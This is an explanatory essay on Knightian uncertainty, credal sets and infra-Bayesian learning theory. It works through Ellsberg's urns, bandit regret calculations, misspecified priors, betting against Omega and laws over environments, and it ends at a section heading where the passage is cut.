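# Knightian uncertainty and ontology in learning theories built on imprecise probability

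## What do Knightian uncertainty, credal sets and hypotheses mean in a theory of learning?

Imprecise probability is a family of theories of belief and decision in which an agent may hold a set of probability distributions instead of the single distribution standard probability theory requires. In a learning theory built on this idea, an agent repeatedly acts and observes what happens, and its hypotheses can specify the probabilities of some events while leaving those of others open. The most developed theory of this kind is infra-Bayesianism, the work of Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and colleagues. Its terms for uncertainty without probabilities come from economics and philosophy, and its terms for learning come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

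### Risk, uncertainty and an urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He thought the practical difference was whether people can group similar cases. With a risk, they know how outcomes are distributed across the group, either by calculation or from past statistics, so an insurer can pool the cases until little doubt about the total remains. With an uncertainty, nobody can form the group because the situation is too close to unique. His best example was people's judgements about future events, which he thought guide most of their conduct.

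Knight thought that the difference between risk and uncertainty does not always matter for action. He wrote that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into a fraction and treats it like any other probability. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage later made this idea precise by proposing to infer an agent's probabilities from its bets. For example, someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow regards rain as more probable. Savage proved that if a person's choices obey a short list of postulates, the comparisons inferred from them behave as comparisons of probability should. For anyone whose choices obey those postulates, Knight's uncertainty therefore reduces to risk.

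Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people neither obey Savage's postulates nor wish to. The best known involves two urns, each with 100 balls, all red or black. The bettor knows nothing about the proportion of colours in Urn I, but knows that Urn II has 50 balls of each colour. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour they would rather bet on a draw from Urn II than from Urn I. No probabilities fit these choices, because preferring Urn II for red implies that red from Urn I has a probability below 1/2, preferring it for black implies the same for black, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

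Forty years earlier, Knight had imagined the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, that a man who does not know the proportion would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's evidence against him was informal, collected by his own account under "nonexperimental conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many subjects in later experiments chose as Ellsberg's respondents did, though some experiments find the pattern rarer than people usually suppose. It also reports that Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the pattern to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it. For a theory of learning, how often the pattern occurs matters less than the fact that it can occur. A person can make settled, deliberate choices that no single probability explains, so a theory that allows for such a state of mind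 needs something other than a single probability to represent it. Here, Knightian uncertainty means uncertainty for which the agent assigns no single probability, which is different from assigning one with little confidence. Someone who considers every composition of Urn I equally likely assigns red a probability of 1/2, and so has no Knightian uncertainty about the draw.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

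A credal set, which is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions, replaces the single distribution. "Closed" means that the set contains its boundary, and "convex" means that if two distributions belong to it, so does every weighted average of them. For an urn with two colours, the probability p of red determines the distribution, so a credal set is an interval of values of p. With no information about Urn I, p ranges over [0, 1]. If someone reliable tells the bettor that at most 25 balls are red, p ranges over [0, 1/4].

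Each distribution in the set gives a bet its own expected value. If f(ω) is what the bet pays when the world is in state ω, the expected value under p is E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), the sum of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The lower expectation of f over a credal set C is the smallest of these values, and the upper expectation is the largest:

lower expectation of f = min { E_p(f) : p in C }, upper expectation of f = max { E_p(f) : p in C }.

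A bet that pays $1 if a ball drawn from Urn I is red has an expected value of p dollars, where p is the probability of red. With no information about the urn, p could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet has a lower expectation of $0 and an upper expectation of $1. The same bet on black is worth 1 − p dollars and has the same bounds. For Urn II, both bets have a lower expectation of $0.50. An agent that ranks bets by their lower expectations therefore prefers Urn II for either colour, as Ellsberg's respondents did. These preferences are consistent because the agent does not assign a single probability to red from Urn I. If the agent learns that at most 25 balls in Urn I are red, the lower expectation of the bet on red stays at $0 and its upper expectation falls to $0.25, while the lower expectation of the bet on black rises to $0.75.

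Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary expectations do. When bets have different worst cases, the lower expectation of a combination can exceed the sum of their separate lower expectations. Under complete ignorance, each bet on Urn I has a lower expectation of zero, but someone who holds both bets receives a dollar whatever happens. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back has a similar effect. The chance of winning is then p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for every composition of the urn, so the lower expectation rises to fifty cents.

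Ranking bets by lower expectation differs from "minimaxing", Ellsberg's term for judging each bet by its worst payoff, which he insisted his respondents were not doing. Minimaxing cannot separate the bets in his examples, because every one of them can pay nothing. The lower expectation averages payoffs under the worst distribution in the credal set, so it can use what the agent does know. Ellsberg's other urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, so the possible distributions over red, black and yellow are (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) with λ anywhere between 0 and 2/3. A $100 bet has a lower expectation of $33.33 on red, $0 on black, $33.33 on "red or yellow", and $66.67 on "black or yellow", since exactly two thirds of the balls win the last bet. The agent therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which is the answer Ellsberg heard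 most often. The credal set represents exact knowledge about red, almost no knowledge about how the rest divides, and the constraint that the probabilities of black and yellow sum to 2/3. Separate intervals of [0, 2/3] for black and yellow would omit that constraint.

Full worst-case evaluation is probably too pessimistic to describe how people decide. Ellsberg thought that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting the worst. A theory of learning has a different reason to use worst-case evaluation, because a policy with a good lower expectation is guaranteed to do well in expectation under every distribution in the set.

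The demand for convexity looks like an extra assumption, and for a real urn it even looks false. An urn of 100 balls can give red only the probabilities 0, 1/100, 2/100 and so on up to 1, with gaps in between. Filling the gaps changes no lower expectation, however. If r is a weighted average of p and q, with weight α on p, then

E_r(f) = α E_p(f) + (1 − α) E_q(f),

and an average of two numbers is never smaller than the smaller of them. Adding r to a set that already contains p and q cannot lower the minimum. Adding the boundary is equally harmless, and it ensures that the minimum is a value some member of the set attains. An agent that looks only at lower expectations makes the same choices with a set of distributions as with the smallest credal set around it, so the theory may as well use credal sets throughout.

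The philosopher Isaac Levi, who named credal sets in the 1970s, had another reason for wanting them to be convex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he saw the set as a record of conflict between rival distributions. He held that an agent undecided between two of them should not rule out any weighted average, since each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict. The supplement finds his argument less than clear and objects that two distributions can agree that certain events are independent while their average makes them dependent. This objection matters if the set is supposed to list opinions someone might come to hold, but including the averages does not change the minimum expectation. The statistician Peter Walley built the general theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He called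 the lower expectation the "lower prevision" and interpreted it as the highest price an agent is sure it would pay for the bet. Someone who knows that at most 25 balls are red should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on black.

### An agent that learns

Ellsberg's bettor bets on a single draw, but a learner makes a long series of choices and can use earlier results to inform later ones. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation, and the record of both up to some moment is a history. A policy is a rule that picks the next action after every possible history. An environment is a complete rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history. Together, a policy and an environment determine a single probability distribution over histories. If histories have rewards, each policy has an expected total reward in each environment.

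Suppose a gambler has 100 rounds on a machine with two arms. Arm B pays a dollar half the time. Arm A pays a dollar at a fixed rate of either 80 or 20 per cent, and the gambler does not know which. These two possibilities are the hypotheses, and each is an environment. A prior assigns probabilities to the hypotheses before any evidence comes in, say 1/2 to each. If the gambler pulls A once and it pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 80 per cent hypothesis from 1/2 to 0.8.

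Regret is the expected reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true hypothesis. Such a person would pull A every time if A is generous, earning $80, and B every time if A is stingy, earning $50.

| Policy for 100 rounds | Regret if A pays 80% of the time | Regret if A pays 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | $0 | $30 |
| Always pull B | $30 | $0 |
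| Pull A once, stay if it pays, otherwise move to B for good | $5.94 | $6.24 |

The last row is calculated as follows. If A is generous, there is a 0.2 chance that it fails on the first pull and sends the gambler to B, which costs 30 cents a round for 99 rounds, or 0.2 × 0.3 × 99 = $5.94 in expectation. If A is stingy, the first pull costs 30 cents, and there is a 0.2 chance that it pays out and keeps the gambler on A, which adds the same $5.94. Weighted by the prior, the expected regret is $6.09, against $15 for either policy that never switches machines.

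Six cents a round is still not learning in the strict sense, because the figure stays near six cents however long the game lasts. A gambler who tests A more often in longer games, for instance about √T times in a game of T rounds, does better, because the cost of testing per round and the risk of a wrong verdict both approach zero as T grows. A set of hypotheses is called learnable if some family of policies makes the loss per round approach zero under every hypothesis in the set. A set may not be learnable if, under its hypotheses, a single early mistake causes losses forever.

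All of these calculations assume that one of the two hypotheses is true. The name for that assumption is realizability: the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose instead that A pays on the first round and never again. The policy in the last row stays with A and finishes with $1, while the best policy takes the first dollar and moves to B for an expected total of $50.50. The regret is $49.50, and the bound of $6.24 was never a promise about this machine. (A gambler who went on updating the prior would leave A fairly soon. But nothing in the table guarantees that either.)

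Credal sets let a hypothesis describe some features of an environment and leave others open. Suppose the casino changes arm B's chance of paying out from round to round, on a schedule the gambler cannot work out, but keeps it between 0.4 and 0.6. The gambler can hold the single hypothesis that the chance lies in [0.4, 0.6] on each round, instead of treating every schedule as a separate environment with its own prior probability. Under this hypothesis, always pulling B has a lower expectation of $40, and the hypothesis is true whichever schedule the casino uses within that range. Infra-Bayesianism works with hypotheses of this type, called laws. A law assigns to each policy a credal set over possible histories, and infra-Bayesianism places an ordinary prior over the laws.

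### The states in which hypotheses are stated

Every definition so far assumed a list of states, such as red and black or pay and no pay. Here, an ontology is the set of states and distinctions an agent uses to state its hypotheses. Philosophers often call the members of such a set possible worlds. The set an agent uses affects what its knowledge looks like. *Introduction to imprecise probabilities* (Quaeghebeur, 2024), a summer-school lecture, gives the example of a sample of eight people whose blood group matters for the choice between two treatments. An expensive test finds three people with group A, two with B, one with AB and two with O. A cheap test cannot distinguish A from B, so its results are five people with "A or B", one with AB and two with O.

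In an ontology with the three states "A or B", AB and O, the cheap test gives exact frequencies of 5/8, 1/8 and 2/8. In the ontology with four blood groups, the same results give only a credal set, in which the share of group A can be anything from 0 to 5/8. The first treatment has an effectiveness of 0.5 for group A, 0.6 for B, 0.7 for AB and 0.1 for O, and the second has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. With the expensive test, the second treatment has the higher expected effectiveness, at 0.4625 against 0.45. With the cheap test, the two tie, each with a lower expectation of 0.425 and an upper expectation of 0.4875. The first does worst if all five people in the "A or B" state have group A, and the second does worst if all five have group B.

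A credal set, however wide, contains only probability distributions over the possibilities in its ontology. Under total ignorance about Urn I, every distribution in the set still gives probability 1 to "red or black", and a green ball is not among the possible outcomes. Levi's account of belief allows for this by separating an agent's probabilities from what the agent takes for granted. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of his view, someone drawing marbles from an urn takes it for granted that no evil demon is interfering with what they see.

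These definitions raise three questions about learning. The first is what hypotheses must be like for regret to fall. A learner can always make a hypothesis safe by widening it, but if its only hypothesis is that anything may happen, it has nothing to learn. The second is what should happen to the beliefs and choices an agent stated in the old terms when the clinic buys the better test and one state splits into two. The third is whether an agent that knows its list of states may be incomplete must leave room in its hypotheses for the green ball and the demon, and if so, how much.

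## Why would a learner leave part of the world undescribed?

The gambler's regret figures held because one of the two hypotheses about arm A was true. Outside a casino, no list of hypotheses comes with that guarantee. A learner can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, and the world is far more complicated than any of them. A longer list does not help, because every hypothesis on it has the same limit. The assumption that the list contains the truth is called realizability. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, call it a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on learning without realizability, adds that it can be difficult to verify.

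### A learner inside the world it models

The problem gets worse when the learner is itself part of the world. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy gave two reasons why an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. One is a paradox of self-reference: an agent that reads a prediction of its next action can do the opposite. The other concerns computing costs. An agent that weighs a thousand hypotheses does at least the work of running all thousand, so it is more complex than any one of them. An exact hypothesis about a world that contains the agent would have to reproduce all of that work, including the running of the hypothesis itself. The introductory essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the name irreflexivity for this limit. (The argument from cost assumes that a learner must be able to run its hypotheses, which not everyone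 accepts.)

Irreflexivity does little harm to an agent predicting the weather, since the weather does not depend on the agent's reasoning, but it matters much more when the environment contains other agents trying to predict the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies. Each shows one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match, while Bob wins if they differ. Each assumes that the other follows a deterministic strategy from a class H, and can learn to predict any strategy in H and play the winning reply. If both of their own strategies belonged to H, both would eventually predict correctly and win nearly every round, but only one player can win each round. So at least one of them must be playing a strategy outside H, and the other faces a world that none of their own hypotheses describes.

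A prior has a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to what the other players actually do. The grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993, is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every strategy in the class cooperates until some set time, or forever, and defects permanently once anyone has defected. A player who expects the opponent to defect at round 50 does best to defect just before, and that plan is also in the class. But the class is so small that all a player can learn about the opponent is when they will stop cooperating.

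For larger classes, the obvious method of running the opponent's program never finishes, because Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It can answer at random when a probability lies exactly at the threshold in the question. For example, a program might query the oracle about which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then give the other. The oracle answers by a fair coin toss, so both outputs have probability 1/2 and no contradiction arises. Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to build a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class.

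Wyeth and colleagues present this as a solution to the problem, while Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the problem as still open despite progress with reflective oracles. The two positions are closer than they sound. Kosoy and Pathak want a class that is natural as well as general, and all the players in the construction share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that their equilibrium result is natural only insofar as sharing an oracle is. A computer can approximate the oracle to any desired accuracy, but it cannot determine how accurate its approximation is at any point. The construction proves that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but it does not give two ordinary programs, written separately and with limited computing time, hypotheses that contain each other.

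### What a false hypothesis class costs

A learner can have a false hypothesis class and still predict well, so the cost of misspecification depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the range with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next flip of a coin a probability of

(h + 1)/(N + 2)

of landing heads after h heads in N flips. The rule follows from two assumptions: the flips are independent with a fixed but unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. If the coin really has a fixed bias, the rule's probability converges to it.

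Now suppose the coin strictly alternates, starting with tails. The probability of heads settles at 1/2, which is the best any fixed bias can do but misses the simple pattern. After an even number of flips the rule gives exactly 1/2, and after an odd number it leans slightly towards tails just before heads comes up, so it never favours the correct side. The error is still mild, because someone who believes the probability is 1/2 will not accept bad odds on either side.

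The rule does much worse if the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time.

| Block just finished | Flips so far | Probability that the same side comes up again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 3/5 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 2/3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 11/17, about 0.65 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 2/3 |

At the end of each block, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next block. It favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of that block, and because the blocks keep doubling, each spell of error lasts about twice as long as the one before. Suppose that before every flip the learner buys a ticket that pays a dollar if the previous block's side comes up, at a price equal to the probability it gives that side. The tickets never pay, so in long blocks the learner loses an average of about 46 cents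 per flip, and more data does not reduce this loss. By contrast, a learner that predicted a repeat of the last flip would make only about 20 mistakes in the first million flips.

Anyone who sees the pattern can fix the learner by adding a hypothesis about doubling blocks. But for any prediction rule a computer can run, some other sequence always produces the outcome to which the rule assigns the lower probability. Generating that sequence takes slightly more computation than running the rule, so a learner that uses the rule cannot include the sequence among its hypotheses.

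### The bet against Omega

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a betting game with Omega, a stock character in decision theory that can predict what other agents will do. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, A and B, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Omega knows the answers and chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

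Bob is a Bayesian with a single probability distribution, and he thinks the answer to either question is equally likely to be yes or no. He expects to make 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05, so he bets. Suppose he would bet yes on either question. Omega foresees this and, if it can, asks a question whose answer is no.

| True answers | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 1/4 | A | +$1.10 |
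| A yes, B no | 1/4 | B | −$1 |
| A no, B yes | 1/4 | A | −$1 |
| A no, B no | 1/4 | A | −$1 |

Bob's expected payoff is 1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475. It is the same for any other pair of answers, because each pair has a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions.

Ingrid agrees with Bob about the questions but assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses between them. Her credal set contains every joint distribution in which the answers are independent and even, whatever the rule for choosing the question. The table above shows one of these distributions. If she plans to bet on both questions, her lower expectation is −$0.475. Betting on only one is slightly worse, at −$0.50, because Omega can ask that question exactly when she has it wrong. Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution in the set, so she refuses.

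The essay calls Bob's situation a Dutch book, a set of bets that look fair beforehand but together guarantee a loss. A single round doesn't guarantee a loss, since Bob wins a quarter of the time, but he is almost certain to lose over many rounds. Another possible objection is that Omega knows more than Bob, whereas the bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book should not know more than the bettor. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider this objection to a similar bet of their own in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, and answer it by having an outside predictor prepare the bet for a seller who never learns its contents. The same change would work here.

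Bob loses because he assumes that his bet does not influence the true answer, so he gives "yes" the same probability p whichever way he bets. Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2, so he values at least one of the two bets at five cents or more and can never conclude that both are bad. If he decides that Omega is probably tricking him into saying "yes" and lowers p to 0.3, then "no" looks like an excellent bet.

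In Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are correct 75% of the time. A purchased box therefore contains money only 25% of the time, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects an action causes, still recommends buying. At least one box must contain money, so one of them has at least a 50% chance of holding $3 and seems worth at least 50 cents more than its price. Evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the seller's prediction, recommends buying neither box, and it does so using ordinary probabilities, without credal sets.

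The two kinds of Bayesian differ more under repeated play. If Bob keeps his causal assumption, he notices that yes keeps losing, switches to no, and finds that Omega has foreseen the switch. He could instead give a prior probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that he will lose three bets in four whichever side he takes, and 99 per cent to the hypothesis that he will lose half. Each loss multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. Bob should stop betting once the probability of that hypothesis passes about 9.5 per cent, which takes around 18 rounds with typical luck and costs him about $8.50. He then refuses every bet, so his average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

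A Bayesian can therefore escape Omega if the right hypothesis is on the list. Ingrid's set already covers every way of choosing the question, so she does not need to think of Omega's method. This protection can reduce her earnings when the questioner is harmless. If an honest host picks the question by tossing a coin, Bob earns five cents a round, while Ingrid earns nothing unless she can learn that the host is honest.

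Her refusal also depends on Omega being able to predict her. If she can toss her own coin after hearing the question, she is right half the time under every distribution in her set, so her lower expectation is five cents and she should bet. Bob has no reason to toss a coin, since by his own probabilities it is never better than choosing his preferred side. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about causal decision theorists. They also describe a seller who empties the boxes on seeing a buyer randomize, which makes the coin useless.

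### Do limited Bayesians need anything new?

Many Bayesians think that Knightian uncertainty requires no new mathematics. In their view, the term covers several familiar states of knowledge in a reasoner with limited time and memory. Sometimes the reasoner has failed to think of the right hypothesis. It can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", consider whether surprises would tend to make an event more or less likely, and adjust. Sometimes it gives an event a probability of 50 per cent but expects that figure to change a lot, so it has reason to seek more information and avoid commitments that are hard to undo. At other times it has only a vague sense of how likely an event is, but it still has to act, so it should use its best estimate.

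Bayesians can also represent the difference between a well-founded probability of 1/2 and a shaky one. Suppose someone has flipped one coin thousands of times, with heads close to half the time, and nobody has ever flipped a second coin. A Bayesian can assign both coins a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next, but assign different probabilities to longer sequences of flips. If each coin lands heads nine times in a row, the probability of a tenth head stays near 1/2 for the tested coin, while Laplace's rule raises it to 10/11 for the new one.

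This reply is right that a single number for the next flip need not hide how little the agent knows, but the figure of 10/11 depends on treating every bias as equally likely, which nothing known about the new coin supports. After nine heads, someone certain that the coin is fair would still give a tenth head a probability of 1/2, while someone certain that it has two identical faces, equally likely to be heads or tails, would give it a probability of 1. All three priors treat heads and tails alike and agree on 1/2 for the first flip. An agent with no further evidence could average them, but it would have to invent the weights. The case against always having a precise best guess is that the evidence sometimes does not single one out, and stating one anyway claims knowledge the agent lacks. A credal set built from these priors gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 on the first flip and,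 after nine heads, anything from 1/2 to 1 on the tenth.

An agent can also choose by comparing lower expectations, so the need to act does not settle the dispute. Bayesians can fairly respond that the ends of an interval are precise numbers too, and often just as hard to justify. Why should the casino's range be 0.4 to 0.6 and not 0.39 to 0.61? This objection is strongest when the bounds are guesses, and much weaker when they come from something the agent knows, such as a reliable report that at most 25 balls are red.

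A more practical problem is that a learner cannot use Bayes' rule to update the hypothesis "something I haven't thought of" without making up a number. The rule requires the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and this hypothesis does not specify one. The number the learner chooses determines how quickly the probability reserved for this hypothesis grows when the others predict the data poorly.

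Credal sets offer a more definite way to leave part of the world undescribed. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits and a hypothesis that every other bit is 0 while the rest can be anything. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions that fit. She replied that any average makes definite predictions about the bits the hypothesis leaves open. An agent can also compute only with fairly simple distributions, so a Bayesian has what she called a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

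Unwanted predictions can do real damage. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0 and every odd-numbered bit is 1, and a Bayesian starts with two hypotheses:

- Even bits are always 0, and odd bits are fair coin flips.
- Even bits are 0 with probability 0.6, and odd bits are always 1.

Each pair of bits has a probability of 0.5 under the hypothesis that is exactly right about even bits, and 0.6 under its rival. The odds therefore move towards the rival by a factor of 1.2 with every pair, or about 9,000 after 50 pairs. If the agent earns money only from predicting even bits, it has now almost discarded a hypothesis that predicts them perfectly, because of a filler assumption about the odd bits. A third hypothesis that combined the correct halves of both would fix this example. But when the odd bits follow no pattern the agent can compute, it has no such hypothesis, and it does better to leave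 those bits undescribed.

### Competing with a fixed set of policies

Learning theory already has a standard way to do without realizability. In agnostic learning, the learner makes no assumption about the environment and tries only to do nearly as well as the best policy in a fixed set Π. If V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, it looks for a policy π̂ such that, with high probability,

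V(π̂) ≥ max { V(π) : π in Π } − ε

for some small ε. Such a learner can beat Omega without any hypothesis about Omega. With three options for each of two questions, there are nine fixed policies. If Omega predicts whichever policy the player is currently using, a player who tries each for a while will find that eight of them lose money and that refusing everything does not.

This approach works best in supervised learning, where the learner predicts labels for examples. Jia and colleagues describe the theory for yes-or-no labels as complete. A class of hypotheses is agnostically learnable exactly when it has a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many examples the class can label in every possible way. Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data is then close to the best method. Each labelled example tests every hypothesis, because we can compare its label with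 what each hypothesis would have predicted.

An agent that acts cannot compare all its policies this way, because a sequence of actions shows only how well the policies that would have taken those actions perform. With two actions at each of 20 steps, a random sequence agrees with a given policy about once in a million attempts. With A actions and H steps, estimating how well every policy performs from random play takes on the order of A^H × log|Π| / ε² attempts. The learner could instead try each policy separately, or learn the whole environment if it has few enough states, but Jia and colleagues report that in the worst case no method needs substantially fewer attempts than the best of these options. Some large sets of policies are still manageable. For example, if each policy departs from a default action in only one situation, there are few possible sequences of actions, and the number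 of attempts grows only polynomially with H.

Better access to the environment does not always make the problem tractable. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) proved that the problem remains intractable in general when the learner has a simulator that can return to any state it has already seen, even if Π contains the best possible policy. It is also intractable when the learner can instead start from a well-spread sample of states. They attribute the difficulty to the need to explore and to the way later mistakes distort the value of earlier choices. They found an efficient method for learners with both kinds of access in environments where a small number of hidden states produce all the observations.

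Kosoy and Pathak add that agnostic learning can require too much computation even in supervised problems where the realizable version is easy, and that in bandit problems the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. They propose still assuming that one hypothesis in the class is true, but letting each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. An adversary may fill in the rest in any way the true hypothesis allows, and the learner competes with someone who knows that hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The assumption is much easier to satisfy when the hypotheses are partial. The gambler's range for arm B, for instance, covers even schedules the gambler could never compute.

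## How does a hypothesis made of many possible environments guide belief and choice?

The range [0.4, 0.6] for arm B fits many environments, one for each schedule the casino might follow. To choose a policy, the gambler has to combine these environments into a single hypothesis and work out what each policy is worth under it. The gambler also needs a rule for revising the hypothesis as results come in, which is harder than revising ordinary probabilities.

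### From environments to laws

A set of environments determines a law Λ, which assigns a credal set to every policy π. Each environment gives a distribution over histories when π interacts with it, and Λ(π) is the smallest credal set that contains all of these distributions.

For example, suppose pressing a button turns on a light with probability 1/12 in one environment and probability 1 in another. For any policy that begins by pressing the button, the law gives a credal set containing every distribution in which the light comes on with a probability between 1/12 and 1. For a policy that begins by waiting, the credal set depends on what the light does in each environment when nobody presses the button.

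Different sets of environments can produce the same law. Suppose the agent picks 0 or 1 and then sees 0 or 1. One environment always shows 0 and another always shows 1. Adding a third that copies the agent's choice changes nothing, because whichever number the agent picks, one of the first two environments would have shown the same thing. For this reason Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, treat the law as the hypothesis and the set of environments as one way to build it. (The two are Appel and Kosoy.)

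If an agent picked its number at random, the copying environment would matter, because it would produce a correlation that the other two cannot. The theory avoids this by using only deterministic policies. Tossing a coin becomes an action, and the environment supplies the result. A hypothesis can then leave open whether the coin is fair, or whether a predictor can see how it will land. Ingrid's coin protected her from Omega only because the toss was fair and hidden from Omega under every distribution in her set.

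A law can also assign credal sets to policies directly, which lets it describe an environment that reacts to the policy itself as well as to the actions. In the standard example, Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box is worth 10α dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so the player should leave the transparent box whenever α exceeds 0.55. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, and it consistently chose the better option in this problem. The result is a check that laws can represent such problems. The agent had nothing to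 learn, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box here.

Ordinary environments react only to actions, but Diffractor and Vanessa found a way to use a set of them to represent a predictor that responds to the agent's policy. For each policy, the set includes an environment in which the predictor expects that policy. An agent that acts against the prediction receives a very large reward from then on, so they call this the Nirvana trick. An environment with a wrong prediction is then too good to be the worst case, so the worst case is one that predicts the agent correctly. The trick can fail when a wrong prediction keeps the agent from reaching the choice that would refute it.

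### Regret against a law

The value of a policy under a law is the lower expectation of its total reward R:

V_Λ(π) = min { E_p(R) : p in Λ(π) }.

Regret against the law is the gap between the best value any policy can achieve and the value of the policy in question:

Reg_Λ(π) = max { V_Λ(π′) : π′ any policy } − V_Λ(π).

If a policy has a regret of $9 against the true law, its expected reward in every environment the law allows is at most $9 below the best possible guarantee. This is a fairly modest target. Kosoy and Pathak compare it with smoothed online learning, where an adversary also picks distributions from a credal set but the learner competes with the best hypothesis in hindsight, which is harder. But the learner in that setting knows the credal set from the start, while an infra-Bayesian learner has to learn which law is true.

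In a variant of the gambler's 100-round example, the casino can change both arms' chances of paying a dollar from round to round. Arm B's chance always stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Arm A's chance stays between 0.7 and 0.9 under a generous law, and between 0.1 and 0.3 under a stingy one.

| Policy for 100 rounds | Value, generous law | Value, stingy law | Regret, generous law | Regret, stingy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
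| Always pull A | $70 | $10 | $0 | $30 |
| Always pull B | $40 | $40 | $30 | $0 |
| Pull A once, stay if it pays, otherwise move to B for good | $61.09 | $30.99 | $8.91 | $9.01 |

For the policy in the last row, the worst schedule under the generous law keeps every rate at its minimum. Under the stingy law, the worst schedule starts arm A at 0.3, which makes an early win more likely, and then drops it to 0.1 for the gambler who stays. If arm A paid at 0.1 from the start, the same policy would earn $36.73. An agent therefore has to find the worst environment separately for each policy.

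The gambler's uncertainty has three layers. Within any one schedule the payouts are a matter of chance, so the gambler averages over them. The gambler has no probabilities for the schedules a law allows, and takes the minimum over those. Finally, a prior gives each law Λ_i a probability ζ_i, and the policy's overall regret is the weighted sum

Σ ζ_i Reg_Λi(π).

If each law has a probability of 1/2, testing arm A once has a weighted regret of $8.96, compared with $15 for either policy that never switches. If the generous law has a probability of 3/4, always pulling A has the lowest weighted regret of the three policies, at $7.50. Minimizing weighted regret is the same as maximizing weighted value, because the best value under each law does not depend on what the gambler does.

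The prior makes arm A worth trying. A gambler with Knightian uncertainty about which law is true would judge each policy by the lower of its two values. That value is $10 for always pulling A, $40 for always pulling B and $30.99 for the test. No policy can guarantee more than $40 if the stingy law is true, and every pull of A reduces that guarantee. This gambler would therefore pull B for all 100 rounds and never find out whether A was generous.

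### Why put probabilities on laws?

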